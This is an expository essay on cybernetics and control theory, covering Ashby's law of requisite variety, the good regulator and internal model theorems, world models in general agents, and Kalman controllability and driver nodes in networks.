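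The comparison does give a practical way to estimate the limits of a regulator. Information about the disturbance has to pass through the regulator and reach the controlled system, so Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He set an exercise about a ship whose captain has two means of control. The ship's telegraph, a dial that sends orders to the engine room, can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds. The wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Adams and colleagues worked out the capacities:

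- telegraph: log₂ 9 / 5 = 0.63 bits per second
- wheel: log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits per second
- together: about 6.3 bits per second

In practice, these controls are normally enough to keep a ship safe, so if full regulation means holding the outcome constant, the disturbances cannot normally exceed about 6.3 bits per second. This calculation applies the law in reverse, since it infers an upper limit on the difficulty of the task from known success. It counts gusts, traffic and shoals only when they call for different actions. Gusts too weak to turn the hull add nothing to the total, however many there are. The wheel provides nine tenths of the capacity, though the telegraph may matter more when the ship has to stop.

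In a second exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of the enemy's total variety. The general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits, which is an even tighter limit. Adams and colleagues conclude that the law "predicts the demise of the General's army". This conclusion is too strong, because Ashby asked only whether complete regulation was possible, and a general can win without cancelling every movement of every enemy company. Most of the ten million bits would not affect the result of the battle, and the enemy commander presumably faces similar limits on communication.

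### Regulators driven only by error

The pilot can correct for the current before the ferry drifts only if information comes directly from the disturbance. Similarly, a mouse that sees a cat coming can reach its hole before the cat attacks. Many regulators get their information later. In one of Ashby's examples, the body makes more red blood cells at high altitude in response to the lack of oxygen, since it cannot respond to the earlier decision to move to the mountains.

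As argued earlier with the thermostat, a regulator driven only by its own error blocks its source of information as it succeeds. We can prove this in the table game by adding the rule that R's move must depend only on the outcome. Suppose that two different disturbances, d₁ and d₂, lead to the same outcome e. R must then make the same move in both cases, so the column for that move contains e in both rows. The table does not allow repeats within a column, so every disturbance must have its own outcome, whatever R's design.

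Thermostats work despite this conclusion because variety is the number of different outcomes, regardless of how far apart they are. Suppose an unheated room would settle at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 °C below its target, depending on the weather. A proportional heater then adds 9 °C for each degree of error that remains. If the unheated room would be d degrees too cold, the heated room settles at an error e for which e = d − 9e, so e = d/10. The eleven kinds of weather still produce eleven different temperatures, but these now lie between 0 and 1 °C below the target instead of between 0 and 10 °C, so all eleven meet the goal of staying within a degree of it.

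Ashby therefore attributed the success of ordinary feedback to continuity. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so if it turns back towards water when it is halfway to death, imperfect regulation has still saved its life. Feedback alone is far less useful where the first error is fatal. A mouse that learned about cats only from their claws would die before it could use the information.

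### Whether the law is a tautology

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. The law is about which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, so no new material, circuit or device could overturn it. Experiments are needed earlier, to find out which outcome each combination of disturbance and response produces.

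He also admitted that the simplest cases hardly need a law. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and distance, the camera obviously needs at least twenty settings. He thought the law would be useful for systems too large to grasp by intuition.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's principle is "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. He argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and that designers who rely on it may miss ways to build effective controllers. He did accept it as one strategy for some control problems.

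The law is a tautology in the sense that every theorem is, since its assumptions already contain its conclusion. *What is a Systems Approach?* (Ryan, 2008) likewise describes it as a mathematical theorem, not a physical law. A theorem can still be useful. Arithmetic doesn't depend on experiment either, but a baker can use it to work out that 40 loaves will not give 50 customers one each. Because the law is a theorem, no phenomenon can contradict it. If a regulator succeeds with fewer responses than the simple formula requires, as the butler and the bacterium do, one of the assumptions is false in that case.

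The law can be misapplied. Ryan points out that its results depend largely on how disturbances are counted, and that this is the assumption to check in practice. Adams and colleagues describe a shop computer on which customers place orders, and which is either clean or infected. If a restart removes every infection, a thousand kinds of malicious software count as a single disturbance, and one response deals with them all. Once an attacker writes a program that survives a restart, that program counts as a separate disturbance, and the owner needs another response. The number of disturbances therefore depends on facts about computers that are not part of the law.

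Dewhurst's warning about missed options is stronger than his charge of tautology. A designer who remembers only the slogan "variety destroys variety" will try to increase V_R by adding responses. The full inequality also contains V_D, K and V_O, so the shop has other options. It could block outside connections, which reduces the disturbances, or store no customer data on the machine, so that an infection does less harm. The owner could also widen the goal, if an hour without orders is acceptable.

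If someone explains every surprising success by saying afterwards that the buffering term K must have been large enough, no result can contradict the law, and "tautology" is a fair description of that use of it. K therefore has to be measured separately, beforehand. An engineer can hold the regulator at one setting, vary the disturbances, and record how often different disturbances lead to the same outcome, then repeat this for the other settings. On a ship, this would mean fixing the rudder and the engine speed and recording where different winds push the hull. Once K is known, the law predicts how many responses the ship needs. If the ship then stays on course with fewer, either someone has miscounted the disturbances or the hull is buffering more of them than was measured in the trials.

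## Whether a controller must match or model what it controls

The law of requisite variety does not require a controller to be at least as complex as the system it controls, or a good regulator to be a model of that system. Many writers draw these stronger claims from cybernetics, but if either were true in general, control would be much rarer than it appears to be. A thermostat is a useful test of both claims because it regulates a room far more complex than itself.

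### Requisite complexity

Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, proposes a "law of requisite complexity", which requires the controller of a complex system to be "at least as complex as the system it attempts to control". The law builds on the work of the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who had treated variety as a synonym for complexity.

Gershenson's example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. It has to distinguish four situations and act differently in each, and if the factory adds two more types, the robot has to distinguish six. This is true, but it supports a narrower claim than the law. The robot has to match only the number of cases that call for different actions, and doesn't have to be as intricate as the crystal structure of the screws' steel.

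Ashby had made a similar point about very large systems, writing that size is "in itself, irrelevant" and that the variety of the disturbances makes regulation difficult. Large systems tend to be harder to regulate because they have more parts whose starting states may be unknown and more places where outside influences can get in, both of which add disturbances. A large system with few disturbances can be easier to regulate than a small one with many.

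A living room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a thermostat only has to keep their average energy within a narrow range. The random motion of so many molecules averages out, changing the temperature by less than a billionth of a degree. Other disturbances, such as cold nights, guests and open windows, all add or remove heat, so the thermostat can counter them by heating more or less. No regulator could keep every molecule in a particular place, because far more of the room's variety would then matter.

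The heater has only two settings, but like the bacterium with its two actions, it can use them repeatedly. If it can switch once a minute, it can run for any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60 in an hour, which gives 61 possible amounts of heat. The walls and furniture smooth out the bursts of heat.

Gershenson's measure of complexity causes a further problem. It multiplies emergence, which is entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, by self-organisation, which is high when entropy is low, so complexity is zero for both perfect order and complete randomness. In the previous section's example, the current carries the ferry 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off course equally often. The entropy of this drift is therefore at its maximum and its complexity is zero, so the law of requisite complexity sets no minimum for the pilot. Ashby's law, however, requires four different corrections if the ferry is always to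 land in the same place. The law of requisite complexity can therefore require too little of a controller as well as too much.

The best evidence for Gershenson's approach comes from traffic lights that adjust themselves to the traffic. Gershenson reports that these lights performed close to the theoretical optimum. At nearly all traffic densities they were more complex, by this measure, than the traffic, and they fell furthest short of the optimum at the densities where they were less complex. The measure may therefore be a useful guide to how adaptable traffic lights should be. However, the comparison covers only the flow of vehicles past the lights and leaves out the engines and the drivers' reasons for travelling, which the lights can ignore.

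### What lowers the requirement

A controller may need less variety if its goal is less exact. Suppose an unheated greenhouse may be anywhere from 0 to 12 °C too cold, and each heater setting adds a fixed number of degrees all night. The gardener needs six settings if the plants tolerate a range of only 2 °C, but two are enough if they tolerate a range of 6 °C. Ashby called lowering the standard a "somewhat trivial" solution, but it may be the cheapest one for a gardener.

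The disturbances may also have less variety than they seem to. Ashby argued that if a regulator's capacity is fixed and the standard cannot change, the only hope is to discover a constraint on the disturbances. One such constraint is that disturbances often repeat. Suppose that in each minute a draught, some sunshine or a cold flask disturbs a laboratory water bath. Over 400 minutes, 3⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁹¹) sequences of disturbances are possible. A regulator that treated each sequence as a separate problem would need an impossibly long list of responses. But the right response to each kind of disturbance is the same every time, so three rules are enough, however long the bath runs.

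The law of requisite variety still holds in this case, because the bath's responses over the 400 minutes have as much variety as the disturbances, about 634 bits. A simple machine produces all of these responses. Requisite complexity does not distinguish the variety of a regulator's behaviour from the complexity of its mechanism.

A third possibility is that one response works against many disturbances. Ashby describes a selector in a telephone exchange that has to find a free line. With 20 lines, each either engaged or free, there are about a million possible patterns. The selector tries the lines in order and stops at the first free one, so it needs only 20 stopping places. The first of these is right for half of all the patterns. Flypaper works without any information about the different paths flies take around a room, because any fly that lands on it stays there.

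A small regulator still cannot control everything about a large system. Ashby thought the law would matter most when the regulator is much smaller than the system. An ecologist with limited capacity may have to choose between controlling virus infections and bacterial ones, and a psychotherapist may have to neglect some symptoms to treat others. Capacity limits the total amount of regulation, but a regulator can use that capacity in different ways.

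### Knowing which response fits

The ferry pilot's corrections helped only when they depended on the current. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, calls this the need for requisite knowledge and, following the Finnish cybernetician Arvid Aulin, gives it its own term in Ashby's law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B.

Here A is the action and B is buffering, which the previous section called K. H(A|D) is the same term as H(R|D) in Ashby's entropy proof, and Heylighen interprets it as a lack of knowledge.

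Heylighen's example is an explorer who carries antidotes to several kinds of snakebite but doesn't know which snake has bitten. Suppose there are eight equally common snakes, and each antidote works against only one of them. If the explorer recognises the snake, H(A|D) is zero and the antidotes can cancel all 3 bits of variety in the bites. If the explorer picks an antidote at random, H(A|D) is 3 bits, which removes the whole benefit of having eight antidotes. If the explorer narrows the snake down to four kinds and then guesses, the benefit is 1 bit. Thick boots would help without any knowledge of snakes, and they count towards B.

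The formula doesn't capture everything that "knowledge" normally means. If the labels on two of the bottles are swapped, the explorer will always give the same wrong antidote for each of those two snakes. H(A|D) is still zero, because the snake still determines the action. A controller's response to each disturbance must therefore be correct as well as consistent.

Feedback can greatly reduce how much a controller has to know. Heylighen points out that a feedback regulator only needs to sense the direction of the error, because repeated corrections will eventually remove it. A thermostat, for example, doesn't need to distinguish an open window from a frosty night. But this method requires time for repeated corrections, which an explorer who has been bitten may not have.

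### Acting at the right scale

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, add that a controller's responses have to be the right size. Their example is the human body, which needs its nerves and muscles to catch a baseball but its immune system to kill a bacterium. Immune cells can respond separately to many small threats, but they cannot move an arm, which requires large numbers of muscle fibres to pull together.

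This creates a trade-off between variety and scale. Suppose a muscle has 100 fibres, each of which can contract or stay slack. If they act independently, they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or 100 bits of variety, but about half of them will be contracting at any time and the total pull will hardly change. If they all act together, they have only 1 bit of variety, but they can produce the full force of 100 fibres. Ten bundles of ten fibres have 10 bits, and each bundle pulls with the force of ten. In this example, the number of bits multiplied by the number of fibres acting together is always 100.

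Norman and Bar-Yam apply the same reasoning to armies. A central command can direct a large force against a large target, because most local details don't matter there. It is badly suited to conflicts inside a village, because local details get lost on the way up to the commander and the orders that come down are too general. For such conflicts, they recommend small special forces units that know the local people and can make their own decisions. The analogy with immune cells makes this task look easier than it is, since outsiders in a village may find it much harder to tell friend from enemy than an immune cell does.

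The trade-off is consistent with Ashby's law, because his table of outcomes already allows for it. If a response is too weak to change the outcome, its cell in the table doesn't contain the desired letter. But counting responses doesn't show whether they are strong enough, since a thousand immune cells could have a thousand different responses and still not stop a baseball.

### The good regulator theorem

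Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". Engineers often built a model of an airport or a river before trying to regulate it, but they could not be sure that they had to. Conant and Ashby also argued that the brain must model its environment because it regulates its owner's survival.

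In Conant and Ashby's theorem, S is the state of the controlled system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome that S and R together produce. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes the bird's flight and the wind, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

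The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator chooses at random between a response that leads to outcome a and one that leads to outcome b. Suppose also that, over all states, a has a probability of 0.7 and b of 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits.
2. The regulator could choose a more often in that state. If this changed the overall probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, so the regulator was not optimal after all. In each state, therefore, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
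3. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without changing anything. What remains is a function from states to responses.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that a regulator that can see the state of the system gains nothing by acting at random. This result is much weaker than the claim in the title. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had seen.

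The main problem with Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is that any function counts as one, even a function that ignores the system. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani gives the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest optimal regulator always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. By this definition, the regulator is a model of the hole's position, although nobody could use it to work out where the hole is.

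The word "every" is also too strong. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but call these unnecessarily complex. Thobani replies that a machine with no randomness may be harder to build than one with a little. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly. In many real control problems, the hard part is working out that state from incomplete evidence.

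A low-entropy outcome can also be bad, like the room that stays at 12 °C. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader imagines a city whose streets fill with garbage unless someone cleans them, and where cleaning works only some of the time. A regulator that does nothing produces the most predictable result, so it counts as optimal. Another reader replies that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it makes the theorem less relevant to anyone who cares which outcome occurs.

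Despite these problems, the theorem has been influential. Thobani lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite it as evidence that brains or robots need internal models. In some of these works, "model" means one that can simulate possible futures, which makes the claim far stronger than what Conant and Ashby proved.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that does apply to every good regulator. They use a different idea of a model, in which a regulator has a model if an observer could consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

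For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C. The room warms by 1 °C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C.

| Heater now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 °C | 20 °C | on |
| on | 20 °C | 21 °C | off |
| off | 21 °C | 20 °C | off |
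| off | 20 °C | 19 °C | on |

These four combinations lead only to one another, so if the room starts in one of them, it will always meet the goal. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. The beliefs also change sensibly. If the room was at 19 or 20 °C and the heater has run for a minute, the room must now be at 20 or 21 °C, and a reading of 21 °C shows that it is at 21 °C. The thermostat then switches to "off", which represents a less precise but still true belief. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information in this way.

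One theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. It assumes that time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance, but the regulator doesn't have to see everything in its environment. The theorem also covers animals that regulate their own bodies, though the beliefs are still about the environment.

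This generality means that the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is where it should be, but there is little point in doing so. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with each clue. A thermostat is between the two, with two beliefs about a room of 10²⁷ molecules. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides what to treat as the agent and what its goal is.

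### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a result from control engineering, is more demanding. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved its best-known version in the mid-1970s. It applies when a controller has to remove an error completely. Once the error is zero, the controller gets no more information from it, but the disturbance is still there and the controller has to keep cancelling it. The controller must therefore be able to generate the cancelling signal itself.

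When a house loses heat at a steady rate, the accumulated error can supply this signal. The controller stores a quantity x that changes at a rate equal to the error e, so dx/dt = e, and sets the heat to u = kx. When the error reaches zero, x stops changing and the heater keeps running at the level it has reached. Engineers call the component that stores x an integrator.

An integrator is not enough for a ship that rolls in a regular swell, because the force that its stabilising fins have to cancel keeps changing. The controller needs a component that would continue to oscillate at the frequency of the waves, ω, even with no error:

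d²x/dt² = −ω²x + e.

Earlier errors set the size and timing of the oscillation, but the designer has to build in its frequency.

In this principle, a "model" is a component that can produce the same kind of signal as the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) emphasises that the controller has to copy the source of the disturbances, and that knowledge of the controlled system serves other purposes, such as keeping the feedback loop stable. The ship's controller needs an oscillator because the waves oscillate, whatever the shape of the hull. Conant and Ashby, by contrast, claimed that a regulator must model the system it regulates.

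The principle needs further conditions. In *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, Sontag points out that a system whose output is zero whatever happens has no error to remove and contains no model of anything. Francis and Wonham required the regulation to be robust, meaning that it must still work after small changes in the system. This rules out, for instance, a heater that holds the right temperature only because someone calculated the heat loss of that particular house. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) describes the requirement as applying only to the "unstable dynamics" of the disturbance's source, so disturbances that die away without help need no internal model. A household thermostat also needs no internal model if it is allowed to be half a degree wrong.

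Wonham (2018) extended the principle to a very general class of systems, including nonlinear ones. Thobani lists four assumptions behind this version:

- The states of the controller and the controlled system depend only on the state of the disturbance source.
- The controller's history reveals the state in which the source started.
- The error eventually disappears.
- When there is no error, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

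Thobani argues that this version still counts too many things as models. When a bicycle rides over bumps that gradually level out, the bicycle's suspension spring has a different length for each height of the ground. The spring meets all four assumptions and mirrors the ground, but it cannot predict the next bump. Thobani considers ruling out such cases by requiring the controller to work without constant contact with the source, but finds that even a rock on a beach can pass this test if someone groups its states cleverly enough. Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that the controller can use.

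This is a strong objection to citing the principle as proof that brains contain models. It matters less for the engineering. The oscillator in the ship's controller meets Thobani's stricter standard, because it predicts the coming waves and the fins act on the prediction.

### Preparing for unknown tasks

A controller has another reason to keep a model if it has to gather information before it knows what it will be asked to do. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem uses this idea. The regulator receives some evidence, stores part of it, and later learns which task it faces. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

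1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Its information arrives in at least two stages, so it has to store some of it.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The possible tasks are so varied that, whenever two pieces of evidence support different conclusions about the system, at least one task requires different actions.

Under these assumptions, the regulator's stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a model than Conant and Ashby's function is.

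Suppose a gambler watches ten tosses of a bent coin and will later be offered a bet on the next toss, at odds that are still unknown. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. If every degree of bend was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss depends only on how many heads there have been, so the gambler can forget their order. But the gambler must remember the exact number, from 0 to 10, because for any two numbers there are odds at which the gambler should accept the bet after one and refuse it after the other. If the only possible bet is at even odds, the gambler needs to remember only whether heads or tails came up more often. The gambler needs a full model of the coin only because the bet could be at any odds.

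*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can achieve many different goals. It defines a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state, though researchers still use the term in several ways (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

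They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assume that, for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. For example, a robot might have to commit itself either to opening a stiff door in more than 30 of 100 attempts or to opening it in 30 or fewer. If the experimenter raises the threshold and the robot changes its choice at about 60, the door probably opens about 60% of the time. The robot's choices reveal this probability even if nobody can examine its internal workings. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such estimates is at most

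√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities. They can still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small absolute error may be many times larger than the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that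 the agent can only partly observe.

The theorem proves that someone could work out a world model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Similarly, if a taxi driver knows the fastest route between any two addresses, a passenger could reconstruct the street map by asking for enough routes, whether or not the driver pictures a map.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can make the best choice every time without its choices revealing how likely each action is to succeed. Its choice of one action over another shows at most which is more likely to succeed.

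## Controllability: which states an input can reach

A regulator with enough responses and an accurate model can still fail if none of its actions can bring the controlled system to the required state. A system is controllable if the available inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its internal state from a record of its outputs. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, trace the best-known test for controllability to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1963.

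Both properties depend on the controlled system and on where the inputs and sensors connect to it, not on how good the controller is. Controllability therefore makes the idea of causal leverage precise.

### Kalman's test

Kalman's test applies to linear systems, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect. Two equations describe such a system:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x lists the N state variables, x′ their rates of change, u the inputs and y the measured outputs. The matrix A describes how strongly the state variables affect one another, B where the inputs enter, and C which variables the sensors measure.

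An input first moves the state in the directions listed in B. These changes then spread to other variables through A, which adds the directions AB, then A²B, and so on. Kalman's test collects all of them in one matrix:

K = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

The system is controllable exactly when K has rank N, meaning its columns contain N independent directions. Higher powers of A never add a new direction, so K omits them. If the rank is lower, no input can move a state that starts at zero out of a restricted set, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Similarly, the system is observable exactly when C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CA^(N−1), together have rank N.

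A cart on a level, frictionless rail has speed x₁ and position x₂. The input u is its acceleration, so x₁′ = u and x₂′ = x₁. The system is a chain in which the input drives x₁ and x₁ drives x₂. B is (1, 0) and AB is (0, 1), which are independent directions, so one input controls both variables. An operator can move a resting cart one metre in two seconds and leave it at rest by accelerating it at 1 m/s² for one second and braking at the same rate for the next. The cart is observable from its position, since its speed can be calculated from a record of positions, but not from its speed alone, since the same speeds are possible from any starting position.

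The operator can make the cart pass the one-metre mark at 2 m/s but cannot keep it there at that speed. Kalman's controllability is weaker than control in the ordinary sense because it requires only that the system can reach each state, not that it can stay there. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, note that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities.

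Now suppose that one pipe feeds two identical tanks without drains, and delivers u litres a minute to each. Then x₁′ = u and x₂′ = u, so B is (1, 1) and AB is (0, 0). The matrix [B AB] has rank 1, but controlling both tanks requires rank 2. If the first tank starts with 50 litres more than the second, it will always have 50 litres more. A stronger pump fills both tanks faster, and a reversible pump can empty them, but neither changes the difference. Controlling the difference requires a second input, such as a valve on one branch of the pipe.

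Most real systems are nonlinear, so engineers usually apply the test to a linear approximation near some operating point. A system whose approximation fails the test may still be controllable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car whose front wheels point straight ahead. In the linear approximation, neither turning the steering wheel nor driving forward moves the car sideways, so the approximation fails the test. But a driver can move the car sideways into a parking space by combining steering and driving.

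### The energy a manoeuvre needs

Kalman's test allows inputs of any size, so "controllable" does not mean "practically controllable". To find out how large the inputs must be, engineers use the controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly the inputs can move the state in each direction within a time T:

W = ∫ e^(Aτ) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀτ) dτ, from τ = 0 to T

The factor e^(Aτ)B is the effect that a brief push still has after a time τ, and the integral combines these effects over the time available. If v is the gap between the target and the state that the system would reach without any input, the least energy that closes the gap is

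E = vᵀ W⁻¹ v.

"Energy" here means the square of the input, added up over time. In a simple electrical circuit, this is proportional to the energy the circuit dissipates. In a cell or an organisation, it stands for effort. Moving the state in a direction in which W is small takes a lot of energy.

Moving the cart one metre from rest to rest in T seconds takes an input energy of at least 12/T³. For two seconds the minimum is 1.5, so the plan of accelerating and then braking, which takes 2, is fairly close to it. For one second the minimum is 12, eight times as much.

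Control takes more energy when the input acts through more intermediate variables. Suppose x₂ drives x₃, x₃ drives x₄, and so on. The table gives the minimum energy needed to move the last variable in the chain by one unit in one unit of time, with all the others at zero at the start and the end.

| Variables in the chain | Least energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 100,800 |
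| 5 | 25,401,600 |

*Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (Sun and Motter, 2013) uses the same chain to show how misleading Kalman's test can be. K is the identity matrix for a chain of any length, so it passes the test as clearly as possible. Yet the Gramian gets exponentially closer to failing as the chain grows.

With ten units of time instead of one, the chain of five needs far less energy, only about 0.025. But Liu and Barabási point out that allowing more time eventually stops reducing the energy needed if the system tends to return to a resting state, because the inputs have to overcome that tendency however slowly they act.

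In large networks, driving more nodes can greatly reduce the energy needed for control. Liu and Barabási consider networks in which a few nodes have very many links. If an input drives only one of the N nodes, the energy needed to move the state in the direction that requires the most energy grows roughly as e^N. If inputs drive N_D of the nodes, it grows roughly as e^(N/N_D). For 100 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10⁴³ with one driven node and about 150 with twenty. According to *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*, a 2022 paper on networks in which influence fades with distance, the worst-case energy needed to control a network from a single node also grows almost exponentially with the distance to the farthest node.

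Energy therefore matters again in a way that Ashby's tables leave out. His crane needs only a light touch because the lever acts almost directly on the height of the hook. When an input reaches its target only through a long series of other variables, the controller may need impossibly large inputs. Adding a few well-placed inputs usually takes much less energy than driving a single input harder.

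### Finding the driver nodes

Kalman's test requires the numbers in A, but for a cell or a food web, researchers often know only which parts affect which. In 1974, C.-T. Lin introduced structural controllability, which can be checked with only this knowledge. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for some choice of link strengths. If one choice passes, almost every choice does, and the exceptions occur only when the strengths happen to satisfy an exact relationship.

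Lin also proved that only two kinds of wiring prevent structural controllability. Either some node can't be reached from any input, or the network contains a dilation, a group of nodes that receive all their influences from a smaller group. The two tanks without drains form a dilation because both depend on a single pipe.

In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási used Lin's result to find the smallest set of driver nodes, the nodes that need an input of their own. Trying every possible set would be hopeless, since a network of 100 nodes has about 10³⁰ of them. They looked instead for a maximum matching, the largest collection of links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If a link in the matching points at a node, the node at the other end of that link can steer it. Every other node needs its own input. If the matching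 contains M links, the number of driver nodes is

N_D = N − M,

or 1 if the matching covers every node. In a chain of four nodes, the matching contains all three links, and only the first node needs an input. In a star, where a hub points at three other nodes, all three links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them. The hub and two of the outer nodes then need inputs, which makes three drivers for four nodes. Computers can find a maximum matching quickly even in large networks.

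Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to dozens of real networks. Full control of a gene regulatory network required inputs at about 80% of its nodes, while several social networks needed inputs at only a small fraction. This fraction depended mainly on how many links each node had. In random networks with many links, the fraction of drivers falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, so with ten links per node it is below 1%. Sparse networks with a few large hubs need far more drivers, for the same reason that the star does.

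The drivers tended not to be hubs, which *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes as the most counterintuitive result. This happens because a hub usually has an incoming link through which another node can steer it, while most nodes that depend on the hub get no link of their own in the matching.

This result assumes that a hub sends the same signal along all its links. Liu and Barabási describe a 2012 model by Nepusz and Vicsek in which each node can send a different signal along each link, as a person can tell different things to different colleagues. In that model, hubs with many outgoing links make the best drivers, and networks whose links are spread unevenly among nodes need fewer drivers than networks whose links are spread evenly. Whether a well-connected person is a good point of control therefore depends on which model fits.

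Some evidence suggests that the wiring does contain useful information. In maps of how human proteins affect one another, researchers looked for the proteins whose removal would increase the number of drivers. Liu and Barabási report that these tend to be products of disease genes or targets of viruses or approved drugs. But the maps are far from complete, and biologists may have recorded more links for these proteins because they have studied them more.

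### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The number of drivers also depends on what a node does when nothing acts on it. In the 2011 calculations, it keeps its value unless the data include a link from the node to itself (a self-link). Cowan and colleagues object that real nodes rarely behave like this. Proteins break down, neurons return to their resting activity, and animals die. Mathematically, each of these tendencies is a self-link. If every node has one, the self-links form a matching that covers every node, so the minimum number of inputs falls to one, whatever other links the network has.

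The single input still has to connect to enough nodes for its influence to spread to all the others. Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input is enough to control a food web "neither reasonable nor practical" and blame the method that leads to it. They think engineers should ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, since almost every system is controllable in the strict sense.

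Suppose the two tanks start empty and have drains. The first loses 1 litre an hour for each litre it holds, and the second loses 1.01 litres. Because the rates differ, the tanks now pass Kalman's test with a single pipe. But for a steady inflow to keep 10 litres more in the first tank than in the second, the tanks must hold about 1,010 and 1,000 litres. To get 20 litres in the first tank and 10 in the second, someone must first fill both to at least these levels and then quickly pump about 990 litres out of each. Even then, both tanks immediately start to drain and the difference shrinks.

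If the drains are exactly equal, even this is impossible. Liu and Barabási point out that a network whose nodes all have the same self-link needs as many drivers as it would with no self-links. Cowan and colleagues' result therefore holds only if the nodes differ in how quickly they return to rest. Lin's theory treats exact equality as a coincidence that can safely be ignored, but it can occur by design in systems built from identical manufactured parts.

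Sun and Motter tested how often such problems occur in larger networks. They simulated random networks with about ten links per node, all of which pass Kalman's test with one driver. For each network, they calculated the lowest-energy input that should reach a target state, and counted the attempt as a success if the calculated final state was within a millionth of a unit of the target. Rounding errors ruined nearly every attempt with few drivers, but the success rate jumped to almost 100% once inputs drove about a fifth of the nodes. More precise arithmetic would help only a little in large networks, because the required precision grows exponentially as the number of drivers falls.

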